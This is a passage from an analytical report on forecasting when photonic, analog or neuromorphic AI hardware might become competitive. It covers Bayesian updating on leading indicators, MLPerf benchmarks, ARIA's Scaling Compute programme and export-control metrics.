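Some forecasters expect AI to transform research before any of this hardware is ready. Cunningham and colleagues cite a prediction by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 survey they also cite, experts gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective computing power would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predictions) gave 8%. The two events differ, but Clark is clearly more optimistic than the survey's respondents.

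If AI starts making design work five times faster at the start of 2029, a ten-year programme that began in 2026 will have seven years left. If design makes up half of the remaining work, that work will take 4.2 years (3.5/5 + 3.5), and the product will arrive in early 2033. The AI systems doing this design work will therefore run on GPUs and other digital chips, and the new hardware will matter mainly afterwards.

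It could matter a great deal then. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to use them:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Once algorithmic efficiency exceeds training compute, further improvements to algorithms achieve nothing until developers get more compute. Only better chips would then allow further progress, and developers would have far more reason to pay for a new paradigm than they do now.

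Very capable AI might also shorten the physical work, for example by designing faster factory tools or robots that build them. If it halved the five years of physical work in the original example and made design five times faster, the programme would take 3.5 years. But those tools would have to be built and tested first. A company that had made a photonic or superconducting chip in a working factory by then would have a head start, because it would already have done some of the work that is hardest for AI to speed up.

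## Leading indicators that a paradigm is becoming competitive

If AI speeds up hardware research, a forecast made today could be out of date within a few years, so a forecaster needs to know which events should change it. A leading indicator is an event that tends to come before wide adoption. A good one is public, hard to stage, early enough to act on, and much more likely if the paradigm is succeeding than if it is failing. Few events meet all four conditions. For example, laboratory demonstrations come early, but failing paradigms also produce many of them, and a billion-dollar order is hard to stage but comes late.

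### How far one sign should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

new odds = old odds × P(sign if succeeding) / P(sign if failing)

Suppose a forecaster gives photonic processors a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, of supplying a tenth of newly installed AI compute by some date. Seeing a sign that is four times as likely if they succeed as if they fail raises the odds to 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. A sign seen in every successful paradigm but also in 90% of failing ones raises the chance only to 11%.

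Another sign of the same strength would raise the forecast from 31% to 64%, but only if the two signs are independent, and they often aren't. A start-up that has just raised $100 million will almost certainly spend some of it on a test chip, so the chip adds less evidence once the funding has been counted. If a funded start-up is only 1.5 times as likely to build the chip when the paradigm will succeed as when it won't, the forecast rises only to 40%.

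### Ten indicators, from weak to strong

The thresholds and notice periods below are rough judgements. The notice periods apply only to a paradigm that eventually reaches 10% of newly installed AI compute.

| Indicator | Threshold | Met by late 2026? | Notice before 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and patents | Several independent groups run complete neural networks | Yes, for all three paradigms | 12 years or more |
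| Funding round | $500 million for computing hardware | Nearly: Unconventional AI raised $475 million | Too variable to say |
| Tape-out | A foundry-made chip runs a standard network, with published measurements | Yes, for all three | 6–19 years |
| Foundry design kit | Any customer can order the computing component, with data on its errors | Neuromorphic yes; photonic and analog only partly | 8–12 years |
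| Whole-system test | A system on sale beats a current GPU server on a language model, per watt or per dollar | No known case | 5–10 years |
| Repeat orders | A data-centre customer buys a second, larger batch at a commercial price | No known case | 4–8 years |
| Release-day support | Leading new models run at competitive speed on the day they come out | No | 3–7 years |
| Cloud price list | Anyone can rent the hardware to run language models | No known case; Q.ANT has a pilot | 3–7 years |
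| Second supplier | Two companies make interchangeable hardware in volume | No known case | 2–5 years |
| Frontier developer's purchase | A confirmed order for at least 1% of a year's new AI compute | No known case | 2–3 years |

Papers and patents are weak evidence because researchers keep publishing as long as somebody funds them. *Understanding the Global Semiconductor R&D Landscape* (Khan, Ahn and colleagues) proposes mapping the papers and patents behind post-CMOS devices for the US government, but acknowledges that such data are backward-looking and that companies keep their research plans private. A company that stops publishing may have abandoned the technology or may be close to a product.

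A funding round shows that investors think a company is worth the risk, but they may still expect it to fail. An investor can sensibly back a company with a 5% chance of success if success would pay 50 times the investment. Unconventional AI, an American start-up working on brain-inspired hardware, raised $475 million in 2025 before it had shown a chip.

A tape-out is when a company sends a finished chip design to the factory. Some of the resulting chips don't work, which is why the threshold includes published measurements. Lightmatter's processor, IBM's Hermes and Intel's Loihi 2 have all passed this threshold, so one more test chip should hardly change a forecast.

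A design kit is better evidence, because a foundry has to measure a component on many wafers before it can tell designers how much the component varies, and it has little reason to do so for a single customer. But OpenLight's kit covers lasers and modulators for optical links, and foundries offer resistive memory mainly for storing bits. An analog designer would also need data on how the memory drifts over the long term. This indicator provides no information about spiking chips made from ordinary CMOS transistors, because design kits for those transistors already exist.

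### MLPerf and other whole-system tests

MLPerf is a set of benchmarks that measure how fast complete systems run or train AI models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, publishes the results. Chipmakers run the tests themselves, but common rules and peer review make the results much harder to manipulate than those in a press release.

According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, entries in the Closed division must use the same model as the reference version, while the Open division allows a different or retrained model. A spiking model, or a language model retrained to tolerate analog noise, would therefore have to enter the Open division, where comparison with GPUs is less direct. Methods that leave the model unchanged, such as Karfakis and Gupta's rotations, might let an analog chip compete in the Closed division.

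MLCommons also sorts entries by availability. "Available" systems contain only parts that anyone can buy or rent. "Preview" systems must qualify as Available by the next round. Inference rounds now come about every six months, so a company that submits a Preview entry commits to a short deadline, and outsiders can check whether it was met. A third category covers research hardware, and a photonic company could enter its prototype there today.

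No photonic or analog processor seems to have entered recent MLPerf rounds, and such an entry would have been news in any of them. *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (insideHPC, 2025) reports 27 participants and five newly available processors, all of them GPUs. *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* (Kanter, 2026) reports 24 organisations and another five new processors in the April 2026 round. *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* (Kim) reports that the accelerators in that round came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) highlights Nvidia's Vera Rubin and a system with 512 AMD accelerators in the September round. *MLPerf Training v6.1* (Hardwareluxx) shows that the largest entries in the November training round used GPUs or Google's TPUs.

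A product's absence from a round is fairly weak evidence that it is uncompetitive, however. Kim reports that Google entered no TPU in the inference rounds of September 2025 and April 2026, though it was then one of only two companies shipping more than a tenth of new AI compute. If half of competitive new products enter a given round and almost no uncompetitive ones do, a product's absence lowers the probability that it is competitive from 10% to only about 5%.

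A good benchmark entry doesn't guarantee customers either. Untether AI, a Canadian start-up whose digital chips put arithmetic beside memory, closed in 2025, the year after it first entered MLPerf Inference in an August 2024 round that also included AMD, Google, Intel and Nvidia (insideHPC, *Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google Debut Chips in MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, 2024).

The GPU results also improve between rounds without new chips. Hardwareluxx reports that software tuning made AMD's existing hardware about 20% faster at training and Nvidia's 20% to 85% faster, depending on the model. A challenger three times as fast as last year's GPU results could therefore be only about 1.6 times as fast as the current ones.

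Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware, offers another test, AA-AgentPerf. It covers systems from one accelerator to a full rack, including designs that keep the model in on-chip memory, and the company publishes results as they come in. Spiking chips for sensors could enter MLPerf Tiny, whose networks are typically under 100 kilobytes (MLCommons, 2025). *MLCommons Releases Latest MLPerf Tiny Benchmark Results for On-Device TinyML* lists the six device makers in the earlier version 1.2 round, which did not include BrainChip or Innatera. BrainChip's partner Edge Impulse has published its own tests of the company's Akida design, but a partner can more easily arrange tests to favour the product.

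### Orders, software and prices

Larger repeat orders are a stronger indicator than first purchases, because a customer places them after measuring the hardware on its own work, whereas it may buy one machine out of curiosity. The accounts of listed companies are the best public source on repeat orders, because auditors check them. BrainChip's product revenue in the first half of 2026 was too small to include sizeable repeat orders.

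The highest level of software support is running a new model on the day it is released, and Lumai's Iris Nova and Intel's Loihi 2 are still near the lowest level. Release-day support is very hard for a chip company to fake because the model's developer chooses the date.

One indicator is a cloud company publishing prices for running language models on the new hardware. Anyone can then calculate the cost of a token, and the company has committed to keeping the machines running for outside customers. Price lists for other uses are not enough. Amazon has rented out quantum processors at published prices since 2020, but those listings don't show whether the processors are useful for AI.

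Q.ANT's photonic processors have come closest to being competitive. iXBT's *Фотонный процессор Q.ANT начал пилотную работу в облаке провайдера* (2026) reports that they are now in data centres of the German cloud company IONOS, where more than 30 engineering teams are developing models for them. The deployment is a pilot, and the company's claim that its processors cut energy use four- to fivefold when used alongside conventional chips comes from simulation. Q.ANT says it could fill an order for 100,000 processors, but it isn't sure its suppliers could keep up. The chips use an old 90-nanometre process that many factories can run, so finding a second manufacturer should be easier than for a leading-edge chip.

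A second supplier is strong evidence because another company has to risk its own money on demand lasting. That risk also makes a second supplier appear late, as happened with high-k insulators.

A purchase by a frontier developer is the strongest of the ten indicators, because the developer can test the hardware on its own models and loses months if the hardware disappoints. Talks about a purchase do not count. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* (Shafiq and Biewer, 2026) cites a May 2026 report that Anthropic was discussing a purchase from Fractile, a start-up that puts memory and computation on the same chip. OpenAI's deal with Cerebras is a purchase, but of digital chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that developers seldom disclose their hardware, so some purchases may stay hidden.

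### Signs that have misled people

Peak operations per second measure what a chip could do if it never waited for data. Shafiq and Biewer report that well-optimised work on GPUs typically achieves 35–50% of the peak, and less-optimised work as little as 10–20%. Two chips with the same rating could therefore differ fivefold in useful output. BrainChip's *Benchmarking AI Inference at the Edge* (2023) makes a similar criticism of tests of small devices. The argument is sound, though BrainChip benefits from it because its chips have low peak rates.

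Efficiency figures for a chip alone omit the energy used by the rest of the machine. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues warn that estimates for photonic hardware often assume ideal connections to the electronics, and *Energy Efficiency in Analog Photonic Processors* (2026) argues that inconsistent benchmarking makes it hard to predict how such hardware will perform at scale. By Amdahl's law, even a tenfold gain on the chip saves little overall if the chip accounts for only a small share of the machine's energy use.

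Letters of intent usually don't commit the customer to buy anything, and a customer can sign them with several rival suppliers. Even HP's firmer agreement with Hynix never led to a memristor product.

### Negative indicators

The clearest reason to lower a forecast is a company leaving computing for another product, as Lightmatter did when it turned to optical links. If half of failing companies would make such a move by a given date and only a tenth of succeeding ones would, the move cuts a company's chance of success from 10% to about 2%. The forecast for the whole paradigm should fall by less, unless the company was the leader or its reasons for leaving also apply to the other companies pursuing the paradigm.

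Other warnings are easier to miss. A company may promise less as it falls behind schedule, as HP did with memristors. It may keep comparing its chip with an old GPU after two newer ones have gone on sale. It may also add a conventional processor for the task its unusual one was supposed to do, as BrainChip has done with Sequora for language models.

### ARIA's Scaling Compute programme

Public programmes, such as DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, can produce indicators that companies would not publish. Britain's ARIA launched Scaling Compute in 2024 to find out whether new hardware could make large-scale AI more than 1,000 times cheaper. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) says the programme began with 12 projects on new ways of computing, networking, and software for modelling whole systems.

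The programme's original target was the cost of training the models in MLPerf. Within a year, reasoning models had shifted some of the demand for computing towards inference, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown how much costs could fall with better algorithms. In *Moving Targets in AI*, Bramhavar (2025), who ran the programme, describes asking the research teams whether to replace the cost target with a hardware measure such as operations per second per watt. The teams overwhelmingly preferred cost, because hardware specifications miss too much and cost is the biggest factor in whether a technology gets used.

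ARIA also decided to pay for continuous measurement of commercial hardware, with quarterly reports until autumn 2027. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025) gives a budget of up to £2 million. The updates are worth the money because the GPUs that new hardware must beat keep improving. If they continue to improve by 49% a year, hardware that in 2034 was 1,000 times cheaper to use than 2024 GPUs would be only about 19 times cheaper than 2034 GPUs.

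A chip 20 times cheaper than current GPUs could take over much of the market and still miss ARIA's goal of a 1,000-fold cost reduction by a factor of 50. Forecasters will therefore learn little from a missed goal, and would learn more from whether chips become 2, 5 or 10 times cheaper.

ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab may supply leading indicators. ARIA has committed £50 million to the lab, and the government's AI Hardware Plan added at least £20 million in June 2026. The lab plans to build a new experimental rack every six months, run real workloads on it and compare it with commercial systems. One early cluster uses cheap and older GPUs, another combines different kinds of accelerators, and a third tests optical switching.

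Readers of the lab's results will need to check whether light is doing the computing or only carrying data. IEEE ComSoc's *Oriole Networks photonic networking platform to be integrated with AMD GPUs/CPUs* (2026) describes a photonic network for the lab, with AMD's chips doing all the computing. Lumai's optical engine is also due to go into the lab, and only a good result from that engine would be direct evidence for photonic computing.

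### Proposals for governments

Shafiq and Biewer argue that governments and forecasters should stop relying on one trend line for all AI chips. They propose keeping a separate profile for each architecture that records what holds it back in design, manufacturing and deployment, then modeling what would happen if engineers removed each obstacle. For analog memory, a profile might list the number of weights per chip, the foundries that can make the cells, and the accuracy of converted models. Shafiq and Biewer expect GPUs to remain dominant until 2028, so a single trend line should do little harm until then.

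Their criticism of export controls is more urgent. US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance:

2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × bits per number

By this formula, a B200 scores about 36,000 and Lightmatter's processor about 1,050, but there is no obvious way to score a spiking chip. Shafiq and Biewer give the limits as a score of 21,000 and a bandwidth to external memory of 6,500 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit doesn't catch chips that keep all their data in on-chip memory. Groq's processor, for example, has no high-bandwidth memory, but by Shafiq and Biewer's figures it can move 150 terabytes a second.

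Khan and colleagues' map of papers and patents would cover the earliest stages, showing where research is growing and which countries pay for it, but it would do little to identify a product that is about to sell. Governments need data on orders and deliveries for that. The sales estimates from Epoch AI could measure progress towards 10% if they included new kinds of hardware as these went on sale. A government could also require developers to name the type of hardware used for their largest training runs, which would fill the gap that Hugging Face describes.

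### How much notice the indicators give

The notice depends on how fast a challenger can outgrow the market. If its share starts at s and its output grows by a factor of G each year, while total sales of AI compute grow 2.5-fold, it reaches 10% after

ln(0.1/s) / ln(G/2.5)

years. The start-up that sold 5,000 photonic processors in the earlier example had about 0.03% of the market. It would need 8.4 years if its output grew fivefold a year and 4.2 years if it grew tenfold. If its output grew only 2.5-fold, it would never get there. This gives the 4–8 years for repeat orders. For comparison, Google's TPUs took at most ten years.

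At the same growth rates, a challenger with a 1% share would reach 10% in 3.3 or 1.7 years, which is why the table uses those figures as the notice from a frontier developer's purchase. For tape-outs, the table adds the two to 11 years that separated past test chips from products. The periods for software support, cloud prices and second suppliers are guesses. If the whole market grew more slowly, a challenger with the same output would reach 10% sooner, and the notice from every indicator would be shorter.

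A frontier training run on new hardware could come with less warning, because it might require only one purchase. If the run needed a new data centre, outsiders could watch the construction. But a developer that installed the machines in an existing building could start much sooner, and the first public sign might be its technical report.
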